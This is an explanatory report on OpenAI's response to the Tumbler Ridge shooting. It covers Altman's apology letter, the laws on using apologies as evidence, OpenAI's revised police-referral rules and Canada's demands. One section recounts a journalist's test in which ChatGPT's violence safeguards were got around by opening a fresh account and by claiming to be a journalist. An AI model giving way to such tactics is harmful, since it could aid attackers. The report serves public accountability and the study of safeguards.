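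It's uncertain what changing the criminal law would accomplish. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, told The Canadian Press that a reform could cover recklessness, wilful blindness, or knowing that an AI program was capable of committing or counselling an offence. An AI can't go to jail, he said, but the people responsible for it might face liability through the company. Prosecutors would then need to show what those people knew. If somebody had read and dismissed a flag on the second account, that would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than if nobody at OpenAI had noticed the account.

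When the second article appeared in November, Sharma called it "deeply disturbing" and repeated her call for stronger regulation. She was already leaving office, and Doerkson became premier the next day. His government will now decide whether to keep pressing Ottawa for the change.

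## Sam Altman's apology to the town

Altman's letter became public on April 24, 2026, a little over ten weeks after the shooting. By then, people in British Columbia were angry at OpenAI for deciding in June 2025 not to report the shooter to the police, and for not mentioning that decision when its representatives met provincial officials on the day of the attack and the day after.

### OpenAI's contacts with officials after the attack

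The meetings were about matters unrelated to the shooting. CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported the timeline that Eby gave journalists on February 23. At about 1:30 p.m. on February 10, Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for artificial intelligence, met the company about regulation. The police announced an active shooter shortly afterwards. On February 11, a couple of hours after the police had named Van Rootselaar, Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met OpenAI's representatives about a possible Canadian office. Global News reported that the two sides had scheduled that meeting weeks earlier. On February 12 OpenAI asked for an RCMP contact, and the province's director of policing connected the two.

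The province said in a statement quoted by Global News that OpenAI "did not inform any member of government that they had potential evidence" about the shootings. Eby told reporters, "The time frame is what makes me angry."

The February 10 meeting doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything, because the police hadn't yet announced a shooting or named a suspect. The February 11 meeting is harder to judge. A couple of hours is long enough to search a database for a name, but the people who came to discuss an office probably weren't the ones searching, and Eby offered no evidence that they knew. By February 12, someone at OpenAI knew enough to want to contact the police. The company asked the premier's office for a police contact but, according to the province, still didn't mention that it might have evidence.

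That is defensible, because evidence in a murder investigation belongs with the police, and a company that gave it to a politician's staff first might have been criticized for that too. But OpenAI also told the public nothing for the next eight days, until the Wall Street Journal published its article on February 20. Some later accounts are unclear about this. The Associated Press story in Newsday, for example, describes OpenAI as having come forward after the shootings, which is true of its approach to the police, but the public first heard from the Journal.

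The RCMP confirmed on the day of the Journal's article that OpenAI had contacted it after the attack. iNFOnews reported that Staff Sergeant Kris Clark also called the headline, which said employees had "raised alarms" months earlier, "somewhat misleading" because the alarms had stayed inside the company. A reader who saw only the headline might have thought the police had ignored a warning.

Eby first responded in a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026), calling the reports "profoundly disturbing". He added that the police were seeking orders to make technology companies preserve any evidence they held. The next day, The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported the province's account of the February 11 meeting. Eby also mentioned the February 10 meeting when he spoke to reporters on the Monday.

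He was blunter by then, saying it looked "from the outside" as if OpenAI could have prevented the deaths, and "I'm angry about that." He said he was trying not to rush to judgment and wanted the company to explain its decisions publicly, through a coroner's inquest or a public inquiry if necessary. Emily Lowan, the leader of the B.C. Greens, said the Journal's report had "sickened" her. Gavin Dew, who spoke on AI for the opposition Conservatives, said the families deserved answers but talked about balancing privacy and individual freedom against prevention.

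### The promise to apologize

Altman spoke to Eby and Krakowka on a conference call on March 5, about a week after OpenAI's safety team had explained itself to federal ministers in Ottawa. O'Leary and members of the premier's staff also took part. Eby described the call as "tough". CTV News' *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge, says B.C. premier* is the fullest report of it.

Eby left the call with commitments that Altman would apologize to the town and that OpenAI would help develop recommendations for a federal duty to report dangerous uses of AI. That evening, OpenAI confirmed both commitments and said Altman would work with Eby and Krakowka to "find the best way to convey his apology". Eby gave Altman some credit for joining the call when he could have declined.

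He also told reporters that everyone on the call recognized an apology as "nowhere near sufficient", though "completely necessary". Seven weeks later he described the finished letter in almost the same words. He had therefore largely settled his public verdict before Altman published the apology, so it is little evidence of whether a better letter would have satisfied him.

Eby's list of participants included no bereaved families. Two elected politicians and the company's executives worked out how OpenAI should approach the town, and Krakowka was the only one of them who lived there. This was practical because the mayor could speak for the community in a way that no single family could, but the people with the strongest claim to an apology had no visible part in deciding when it should come or what Altman should address. At least one family had sued OpenAI in March. Cia Edmonds, the mother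 of Maya Gebala, the 12-year-old with the permanent brain injury, filed the suit in the B.C. Supreme Court, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman ‘deeply sorry’ over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Two local reports, CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge* and Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026), put the wait for the letter at a month. Tumbler RidgeLines was the first to publish the text. The letter is dated April 23, seven weeks after the call on March 5. Krakowka still didn't know when the apology would arrive when he appeared with Eby at a press conference that week. Eby announced there that the RCMP investigation was in its final stages.

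### What Altman wrote

The letter has thirteen sentences and about 230 words. Altman begins by calling the community's pain "unimaginable" and writes that he has often thought of its people over the past few months. He recalls his talk with Krakowka and Eby, who told him of the anger, sadness and concern in the town. To explain the delay, he writes that they had agreed a public apology was necessary, but also that the community needed time to grieve. He adds that everyone grieves in their own way and at their own pace.

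In the next four sentences, Altman offers condolences to the entire community. He writes that no one should have to endure such a tragedy, that he can imagine nothing worse than losing a child, and that his heart remains with the victims, their families, the town and the province.

The apology comes in the tenth sentence, where Altman writes that he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account banned in June. In the next sentence he concedes that words can never be enough, but says an apology is necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the community has suffered. In the last two sentences, he reaffirms his commitment to the mayor and the premier to "find ways to prevent tragedies like this" and promises that OpenAI will keep working with all levels of government so that nothing like it happens again.

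The only fact Altman admits is that OpenAI did not alert the police, which the company had already confirmed in February. O'Leary had also described the human review in her letter to Solomon. Altman does not mention in his letter that anybody at OpenAI had read the conversations, that the company had considered calling the police, or that the conversations were about gun violence. He also doesn't use the word "ChatGPT".

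Altman also doesn't say whether he thinks the decision was wrong. He writes that he is sorry OpenAI did not make the report, but not that it should have. A doctor can likewise be sorry that she did not order a test, even if none of the patient's symptoms called for one. Altman mentions the deaths in a separate sentence, as the community's "harm and irreversible loss", and doesn't say that a call to the police might have prevented them. He may well have doubted that, because the police already knew the family.

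Altman doesn't say who made the decision. He uses "I" for the thinking, the condolences and the sorrow, and "we" for the failure to call the police. "We" is accurate if OpenAI's investigators and lawyers made the decision under Kwon, but if the plaintiffs are right that Altman overruled the safety staff, he is using "we" for his own decision.

Altman leaves out the second account too, although OpenAI had disclosed it two months earlier and CP24's *OpenAI CEO deeply sorry for not warning police* (2026) mentioned it in reporting the letter. This omission matters most because the apology covers only "the account that was banned in June". Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the ban, and Altman expresses no regret that OpenAI failed to notice she had returned. OpenAI had held the second account's contents since shortly after the attack, though it isn't known whether Altman had read them.

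The letter contains no offer of compensation to the families or the town. Its promises about prevention are vaguer than what OpenAI had already put in writing. In February, O'Leary had made specific promises, such as direct contacts with the Canadian police, and had told Solomon that the company would refer the June account under its new rules. Altman could easily have repeated any of these commitments, which would have given residents something specific to check him against.

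### How it compares with a full apology

In *On Apology* (2004), the American psychiatrist Aaron Lazare divided apologies into four parts: acknowledging the offense, explaining it, expressing remorse and making reparation. Lazare considered acknowledgment the most important part. He thought this required the person apologizing to identify who was responsible and whom they wronged, describe the conduct in adequate detail, recognize its effect on the victims, and accept that it broke a moral or social rule.

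Altman's apology is strongest in its remorse, if one takes "deeply sorry" at face value, and it recognizes the size of the loss. He identifies the responsible party only as "we", gives half a sentence of detail, and doesn't admit breaking any rule. He doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't call the police. As reparation he offers future work with governments, which might protect other towns but would do nothing for the people of Tumbler Ridge.

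Nick Smith, an American philosopher, set a stricter standard in *I Was Wrong* (2008). In what he called a categorical apology, the offender and the victims agree on a factual record, the offender accepts blame and names the principle violated, and reform and redress follow. Smith meant this as an ideal that most apologies miss, so falling short of it is not a serious failing. OpenAI and the town could not have agreed on a factual record in April, because the company hadn't released the conversations or said who made the decision, so residents had to decide whether to accept the apology without being able to examine what it was for.

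Smith was also wary of apologies on behalf of groups, since an organization can express regret without any individual accepting blame. Altman had better standing to apologize than a spokesperson, because a chief executive can at least commit the company to reform and pay for redress, but he made little use of that authority.

It would be unfair to expect a short letter to people in mourning to cover everything on these lists. A detailed account of referral criteria could easily have read as an excuse, and some families might not have wanted a letter of condolence to describe the shooter's conversations. Lazare thought that an apology for a serious wrong can come too soon, before the victims are ready to hear it, which lends some support to Altman's reason for waiting. But OpenAI could have published a fuller explanation separately. When Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked about the letter for *Sam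 Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, a spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic and declined to add anything.

### How the town, the premier and the families responded

Eby posted the letter on social media on April 24 and called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families". Daily Hive's *B.C. premier calls OpenAI CEO's Tumbler Ridge apology 'grossly insufficient'* noted that many replies to the post pointed out that OpenAI was only one factor in the tragedy. Public bodies were responsible for some of the others, such as the police visits to the home, so Eby, as premier, had some interest in keeping attention on the company, though that doesn't make his judgment of the letter wrong.

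Krakowka neither accepted nor rejected the apology. A later version of Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* carried a press release in which the District of Tumbler Ridge, the local government, acknowledged that the letter "may evoke a range of emotions" and declined to comment further on its contents. Krakowka spoke of supporting those affected and of "care, respect, and accountability". His position was awkward because he had helped arrange the apology and then had to receive it on behalf of people who might not want it.

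The District looked instead to the coroner's inquest, a public hearing into the deaths that is to follow the police investigation. Two local politicians, provincial legislator Larry Neufeld and federal MP Bob Zimmer, were pressing for a full public hearing. An inquest could address some of what Altman had left out if OpenAI's records were presented as evidence.

The harshest reply came from Edmonds on April 29, the day she and other plaintiffs sued in California. "Did you use ChatGPT to draft your 'apology,' Sam?" she asked in a statement issued through her Canadian lawyers and quoted in CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She called the letter "empty, soulless" and wrote that the town did not accept it. In a longer version of the statement, published in Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI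 over shooting* (2026), she described the decision not to call the police as "a game of chance with our community" in which only the residents stood to lose.

There is no evidence that Altman used ChatGPT to write the letter, and Edmonds probably meant the question as an insult. But most of the letter is generic. Without the place names, the two officials and the tenth sentence, it could be sent to almost any town after almost any disaster. Her remark about a game of chance also describes what OpenAI did more specifically than anything in the letter. The company weighed a risk to other people, who didn't know about it and had no say.

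Edmonds wrote as if speaking for all of Tumbler Ridge, though some residents may have felt differently. The statement is still strong evidence of how the apology was received by one of the families it most concerned.

"After every tragedy, OpenAI promises to do better," the families' lawyers wrote in the lawsuit, but they said it never promises to stop ChatGPT from engaging with users about violence and self-harm. Altman's last two sentences fit that description. The lawyers' alternative is drastic, though, because it could also stop ChatGPT from helping a frightened or suicidal person who had turned to it first.

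Four months later, in a September statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026), Sharma said that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts to address the harm" and that Altman's and O'Leary's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected". OpenAI had changed its referral rules by then, so the complaint is fair only if it is read as Sharma worded it, about the survivors and the bereaved. Altman had never promised them anything specific. Sharma was also preparing to sue the company and did so within three weeks.

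### Whether a court could use the letter

Fear of lawsuits often discourages people from apologizing, so many legislatures have tried to remove that fear by keeping apologies out of evidence. British Columbia and California both have such laws, but the two laws differ greatly in what they protect.

Under British Columbia's 2006 Apology Act, an apology includes any expression of sympathy or regret, "whether or not" the words admit fault. A court may not treat an apology as an admission of liability or consider it when deciding who was at fault, and nobody can introduce it as evidence of fault. The Act should therefore prevent Edmonds from using the letter to prove that OpenAI was at fault in her B.C. lawsuit. It would have protected the apology even if Altman had written that the company was wrong and that its mistake caused deaths.

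California's rule, section 1160 of the state's Evidence Code, is narrower. It keeps out of evidence the part of a statement that expresses sympathy for a person's pain, suffering or death in an accident, if the speaker made it to that person or to the family. The section does not protect statements of fault, so a jury could hear a letter's admission of fault without its condolences.

The section would probably protect Altman's condolences if it applied, but it may not apply. He wrote to a whole community, not just to the injured and the bereaved. The section also defines an accident as something that did not result from a party's willful action. OpenAI could argue that the shooter is not a party to the suits, but the plaintiffs could reply that they accuse OpenAI itself of a conscious decision.

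The tenth sentence is harder to classify. "We did not alert law enforcement" is a statement of fact, but "deeply sorry" can express either sympathy or guilt. A lawyer for the families would tell a jury that people don't apologize for decisions they believe were right. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that decent people regret a terrible outcome whether or not they caused it.

The California rule may not govern the cases. Bond reported that the plaintiffs filed the thirty September complaints in federal court in San Francisco, and The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia also sued in a federal court in California. Federal courts generally apply their own rules of evidence, even when the claims arise under state law, and those rules have no general protection for apologies. They protect offers to settle a disputed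 claim, but Altman offered no settlement. A party's own statement can usually be used against it, unless the judge finds that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the statement's value as evidence. OpenAI might argue that British Columbia's law should apply because the deaths happened there, but courts usually follow their own rules on what a jury may hear.

Even if a judge let the jury see the letter, it would prove little. OpenAI doesn't dispute that it failed to call the police. The parties disagree about what its staff found in June 2025, who decided not to call, and whether a report would have made a difference, and Altman didn't write about any of these points. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the same account looks more useful to the plaintiffs, though a separate federal rule limits the use of later safety improvements to prove negligence.

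The gaps in the letter are consistent with cautious legal advice. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and could expect lawsuits there, so an admission protected by law in British Columbia might still have reached a California jury. The gaps are also consistent with Altman regretting the deaths but still thinking that his company had applied its rule correctly. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

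Neither side appears to have relied on the letter in court so far. Energeticcity.ca and CFJC Today quoted it as background in their reports on the April lawsuits, but the allegations they described are based on what OpenAI did before the attack. The plaintiffs had little need for the letter at that stage, because a complaint sets out claims and the evidence comes later. If a case goes to trial, the families could still ask to put the letter before the jury.

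## How OpenAI changed its rule for reporting users to the police

Federal ministers pressed OpenAI in Ottawa on February 24, 2026, to change its practice. Two days later, O'Leary wrote to Solomon that the company had already loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police and would do more. OpenAI has never published the full criteria, so her letter and the company's April post are the best available descriptions of the new rule.

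### The old threshold and the new one

A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI's reviewers to conclude that there is a credible and imminent risk of harm. The central wording of the test barely changed. In June 2025, OpenAI required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and its April 2026 post still described the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

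| | June 2025 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Target, means and timing | Apparently weighed heavily | A user need not mention them |
| Difficult cases | Staff reviewed them, and company leaders reportedly decided | Mental health and behavioral experts help to assess them |
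| If a case meets the test | OpenAI "may" refer it (wording of August 2025) | OpenAI notifies the police |
| Van Rootselaar's first account | Banned, not referred | OpenAI says it would refer it |

O'Leary wrote that even without those details there might be "potential risk of imminent violence". Taken literally, her wording sets a much lower bar than a credible risk, because almost any violent conversation carries some potential risk. OpenAI kept the word "credible" in April, so she may have phrased it loosely.

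OpenAI has said what a user no longer has to write to be reported to the police, but not what reviewers should look for instead. They might consider how long the user has dwelt on killing, whether the user seems suicidal, or whether there is a gun in the house. Experts can help with those judgments, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether two reviewers would treat the same conversation alike. A looser rule may also be easier to abuse. After the August 2025 post, Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop hoaxers from typing threats in someone else's name to get that person's home raided.

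O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police "if it were discovered today". This is hard to reconcile with a test that still includes the word "imminent", since the attack was eight months away. Either OpenAI now reads the word more loosely, or it no longer takes the lack of a date as a sign that an attack is far off. Hindsight may also have influenced the statement. By February OpenAI knew what the user had gone on to do, and a reviewer who read the same conversations without that knowledge might still hesitate to report the user.

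Eby called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected, according to *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026). He argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them.

### When the rule changed

O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which would usually mean the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI's August post and before the shooting. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* gives the impression instead that the company tightened its protocol after the attack.

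If the letter is right about the timing, and if the autumn changes were enough to catch the June account, OpenAI had a better rule for weeks or months while Van Rootselaar was still alive and planning. It also still had her case on file. Nothing in the letter suggests that OpenAI applied the new rule to accounts it had already banned for violence. It had reason to check them, even though companies don't usually reopen old cases when they revise a policy. OpenAI had loosened the rule because the old one could miss dangerous people, and some of them were likely among the users it had recently banned and not reported.

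The other possibility is that the changes that would have caught the account came after the shooting. O'Leary didn't claim that the criteria of several months earlier would have caught it. She credited the "enhanced" protocol and the company's "continued learnings", which could include changes from the two weeks after the shooting. If so, OpenAI had no adequate rule to apply in time. That would reflect less badly on its conduct in the autumn but worse on the letter, because the earlier improvements it mentions would have little bearing on this case. Dated versions of the criteria would show which possibility is correct, but OpenAI hasn't released any.

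Van Rootselaar was apparently using the second account by September 2025, so the new criteria should also have covered conversations on that account, if anyone at OpenAI read them.

### The promise to look again at old cases

Solomon raised the old cases with Altman on a video call on March 4. According to BetaKit, he said afterwards that Altman had agreed to apply the new standards to cases OpenAI had already flagged and to report any that now met the threshold to the RCMP. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

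An OpenAI spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed stronger referral criteria, but did not specifically confirm a retroactive review. The public evidence that Altman agreed to one therefore comes from Solomon's account of the call.

The size of the task would depend on how OpenAI interpreted it. A year of automated flags from every country could include an enormous number of cases, most of them harmless. The group of Canadian accounts banned for violence, which included Van Rootselaar's, would be far smaller. Solomon wanted the results to go to the RCMP, so he was probably thinking mainly of users in Canada.

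OpenAI did not mention a re-examination in its April post. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a detailed summary of OpenAI's October 30 post, its next major one on violence, doesn't mention one either. If OpenAI has done the re-examination, it could publish how many cases it reopened and referred without identifying anybody.

In May, Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a Texas teenager who may have been planning to attack his school and who spent hours imagining the attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders chose not to contact the authorities. The company knows of no violence by him since. The decision may have spared a boy with violent fantasies a visit from the police, or the lack of violence may have been luck. The case would merit a second look under OpenAI's new criteria, but it isn't clear whether the company has reconsidered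 it.

### The other commitments

In the February letter, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. Two days after the shooting, OpenAI had needed the premier's office to find it a contact at the RCMP. Solomon said Altman repeated the promise on March 4. By the time of the apology in late April, OpenAI said it had created a direct channel with the police, according to the German broadcaster DW. This appears to be the commitment OpenAI has most clearly fulfilled, though it hasn't disclosed whether it has used the channel to report anyone.

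O'Leary also promised to direct users in distress to local services, such as helplines, when ChatGPT knows where they are. In April OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "surfaces localized crisis resources" and encourages people to contact professionals or someone they trust. It was also preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified if the user might need support. OpenAI had promised this feature "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) at the end of February, and two months later it still said the feature was coming "soon". These measures are mainly for people at risk of harming themselves, though they could also reach some potential attackers.

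OpenAI wrote in April that when it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. Its system for detecting repeat violators was already supposed to do most of this in June 2025, when it missed Van Rootselaar. Solomon planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine OpenAI's promised report on its new systems. Without a published detection rate, outsiders can't tell whether those systems work better than the old one.

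OpenAI's promise to review its automated thresholds from time to time is separate from its change to the referral threshold. An automated threshold determines how suspicious a conversation must look before the software flags it. If OpenAI sets it too high, reviewers never see some dangerous conversations, and a more flexible referral rule can't help with those, but a threshold that is too low may produce more flags than a small team can review. OpenAI wrote in April that it continues to strengthen its detection methods and escalation criteria, but it gave no results from any review of the thresholds.

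Two promises concerned Canada's role in the process. O'Leary offered to work with the government on the referral criteria, and Solomon said OpenAI would consider how to include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviews high-risk cases involving Canadians. As Solomon described it, OpenAI committed only to "assessing" how to do this, so it could keep the promise without consulting a Canadian expert about an actual user.

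### The Mother Jones test and OpenAI's response

On April 14, about seven weeks after O'Leary's letter, Mark Follman of Mother Jones tested ChatGPT by posing as someone preparing a mass shooting. He never said outright that he meant to kill anyone, because many attackers hide their intentions. ChatGPT's answers became cautious after a few questions. Follman then set up a new account, which took about a minute, and started again.

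This time the chatbot gave him extensive advice in an encouraging tone, even after he brought up earlier school shootings. Its safeguards started working again late in the conversation. They failed briefly when he said he was a journalist doing research, then worked for the rest of the conversation. The exchange lasted about 20 minutes.

Follman showed it to a threat assessment expert with decades of experience, who spoke anonymously and called the safeguards "sporadic at best". The expert said young attackers are often torn about going through with an attack, so someone should ask them what is wrong and urge them to tell an adult. He was troubled to find essentially nothing like this in ChatGPT's answers. This criticism is more pointed than the one about ChatGPT's failure to refuse, because O'Leary had promised an emphasis on de-escalation.

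The test was one reporter's conversation, mostly in voice mode, so it can't show how often the safeguards fail. OpenAI has also released several newer models since. The test showed how little effort it takes to open a new account, but it didn't check whether OpenAI detects repeat violators, since there's no sign that the company had banned Follman's first account.

Follman also could not see whether the software had flagged his account for a reviewer. A flag would have suggested that the monitoring worked even though the chatbot's own safeguards had failed. He asked OpenAI on April 28 and again on May 4, and the company declined to answer. Its spokesperson replied in general terms that the company had "already strengthened our safeguards", including the way it reports some concerning cases to the police.

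OpenAI announced more specific changes on October 30. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. Constantin reported that this will apply whatever reason the user gives, so claiming to be a journalist should no longer get someone more detail about those attacks. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation that shows someone is fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company plans to withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when nothing suggests a violent purpose.

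Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her first account, so the limits for teenagers might have applied to her if OpenAI had recognized her age. Ending a conversation does less to stop someone who is willing to open another account, as she was. The October measures were due to start rolling out within weeks, and Bot Mutiny said it had not tested them.

### How many users OpenAI reports

According to the October post, OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. On that basis, OpenAI referred roughly one in every 4.5 million users over the quarter, if each referral concerned a different person.

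The number of referrals is not proof that the new rule works, because OpenAI published no figure for an earlier quarter to compare it with. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company also didn't disclose which countries the referrals went to or how many led to an arrest. More users, better software or a few more reviewers could each raise the total even if the threshold stayed the same.

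As a rough comparison, OpenAI now contacts the police about dangerous users far more often than they contact it about emergencies. OpenAI's report for July to December 2025 lists ten emergency requests from governments, and it disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI answers such a request without the usual legal process only if it honestly believes that someone could die or be badly hurt.

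OpenAI wrote in October that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports in support. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to Rijo, the man was accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

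The other link leads to a Florida television station's report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. This may be the same case as the best-documented Florida referral, which concerns a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst. According to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, he began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026 and later threatened to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), citing the Palm Beach Post, reports that software flagged the conversations, OpenAI's reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI, which gave the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest.

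Detectives compared the conversations with messages he had sent the woman, who had kept screenshots. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation and no prison time. His conversations were probably enough to justify a closer look, but the messages to her made the case much stronger. This supports the threat assessment specialists' argument for reporting a concern without being certain of it.

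Neither case is much of a test of the new rule, however. The Florida man had named his victim, described where he would wait for her and set a deadline of the end of the month. OpenAI no longer requires a target, means and timing, but he had supplied all three, so it would probably have reported him under the old rule too. The Brazilian farmer had allegedly named his targets as well. A better test would be a referral of someone who was vague about the plan, as many future attackers are, and OpenAI hasn't pointed to one.

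The two referrals also can't be among the 200 counted for the third quarter, because OpenAI must have made both before it began. The Florida arrest was in May. If the Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days before August 13, they detained him around June 20.

A Florida officer noted that the records OpenAI handed over contained only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian lawyer has made the same complaint. The replies could show whether the chatbot had encouraged a user or was writing a story with them. Leaving them out makes a referral harder to judge and also keeps what OpenAI's own product said out of the file. OpenAI may have a legal or privacy reason for the practice, but these accounts don't include one.

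The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could fill some of these gaps. It's supposed to cover July to December 2026 and include anonymized examples and "relevant data". But Rijo noted that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The number of users banned for violence but not reported would be especially useful, because Van Rootselaar was one of them.

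### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other companies face the same decision. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks. In one of them, in San Francisco, the user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. As at OpenAI, someone at the company made the decision. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report, so users can't look up what would lead to one.

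Google and Meta have general policies that are older than their chatbots. Google's policy allows it to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram provide for working with the police when the company sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither policy requires the danger to be imminent, so on paper both companies could act earlier than OpenAI. But neither policy commits the company to reporting or specifies who would review a worrying conversation with a chatbot. Both companies publish figures on government requests, including emergency requests, but like OpenAI's, those figures leave out the companies' own referrals.

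These differences matter most for banned users. Someone whom OpenAI bans but doesn't report can switch to another company's chatbot, and OpenAI's published rule doesn't require it to warn that company.

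## The Canadian government's demands and the AI Safety Institute's review

On February 20, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's June 2025 decision, no Canadian law required a chatbot company to report a dangerous user to the police. The federal government had also spent much of the previous year moving away from AI regulation. The Canadian Press wrote at the end of 2025 that the government's focus had shifted from "fencing in AI development" to the technology's economic opportunities. Solomon therefore entered talks with OpenAI with little leverage beyond publicity and the threat of a new law.

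### The summons and the meeting with four ministers

Solomon told the Senate of Canada on April 14 that he had summoned OpenAI's safety team within 48 hours, according to the official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A minister can't force a foreign company's staff to attend a meeting, so this was a public request, though OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse. He told reporters only that "all options are on the table" for possible legislation, according to Osman.

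Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI's representatives on the evening of February 24. In her letter, O'Leary named the others as Marc Miller (culture), Gary Anandasangaree (public safety) and Sean Fraser (justice). The four ministers' portfolios covered most of the laws that Ottawa might change. Solomon was working on a privacy bill and Miller on an online harms bill, while Fraser was responsible for criminal law and Anandasangaree for the RCMP.

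In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026), Solomon said he was disappointed that OpenAI had presented "no substantial new safety measures". He said Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". The next morning he told reporters that there had been "of course a failure" (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). The ministers threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI did not improve how it refers safety concerns to the police.

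O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting. She wrote that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police at the ministers' request, so their pressure seems to have produced at least that promise. It probably had less to do with the looser referral criteria. By her account, OpenAI had begun refining them months earlier, so either its team did not explain the change on February 24 or Solomon did not consider it substantial.

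### What Solomon asked Altman for

Solomon arranged the March 4 video call with Altman to seek "further clarity" about these promises and to see them "translated into concrete action", BetaKit reported. Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* quoted the minister's statement after the call. Two of the commitments he listed, the RCMP contact and local help for people in distress, were already in O'Leary's letter. The recheck of old flagged cases and the report on new detection systems were new. OpenAI had earlier promised only to "assess" how to include Canadian experts.

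Other accounts made this last commitment sound much stronger. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported on the same day that, according to Solomon, Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office to help evaluate future threats, where they could influence staff decisions on individual cases.

By April 14, Solomon had told senators he had "demanded" Canadian mental health and legal experts for cases that OpenAI might escalate. He said he had made five requests but clearly identified only four: the experts, the contact with the RCMP, a second look at the past year's flags, and access for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The fifth may have been the local services or the report on new systems.

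He also told senators that one reason he wanted the RCMP contact was that OpenAI's existing system reported to the FBI. A warning about a Canadian teenager might therefore have had to go through an American agency before it reached officers who could visit the teenager's home.

Solomon set no deadlines in his March 4 statement and mentioned no penalty if OpenAI broke its promises. BetaKit noted that OpenAI had not shared the shooter's conversations with the Canadian government, so the ministers couldn't judge for themselves whether the June decision had been reasonable.

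### What the Canadian AI Safety Institute is

Solomon announced in the same statement that he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine "OpenAI's model" and give his office expert technical advice. The government created the institute in November 2024 to study the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for Solomon to use in Parliament, puts the institute's initial funding at $50 million over five years. That money has to pay for outside research as well as the institute's own office.

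The institute is part of the federal industry department, but much of its research happens elsewhere. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds academics, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The briefing lists ten short research grants, two longer collaborations and thirteen government projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, making robots safe and the risks of autonomous AI agents. The institute also tests models jointly with similar bodies in other countries and has a cooperation agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

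The OECD describes the institute's core activities as evaluating advanced models, developing safety tests and coordinating with foreign institutes. This work has little in common with investigating how a company made a decision. The government's own descriptions are similar and mention no power to demand documents, question a company's staff or impose a fine. The institute could therefore see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

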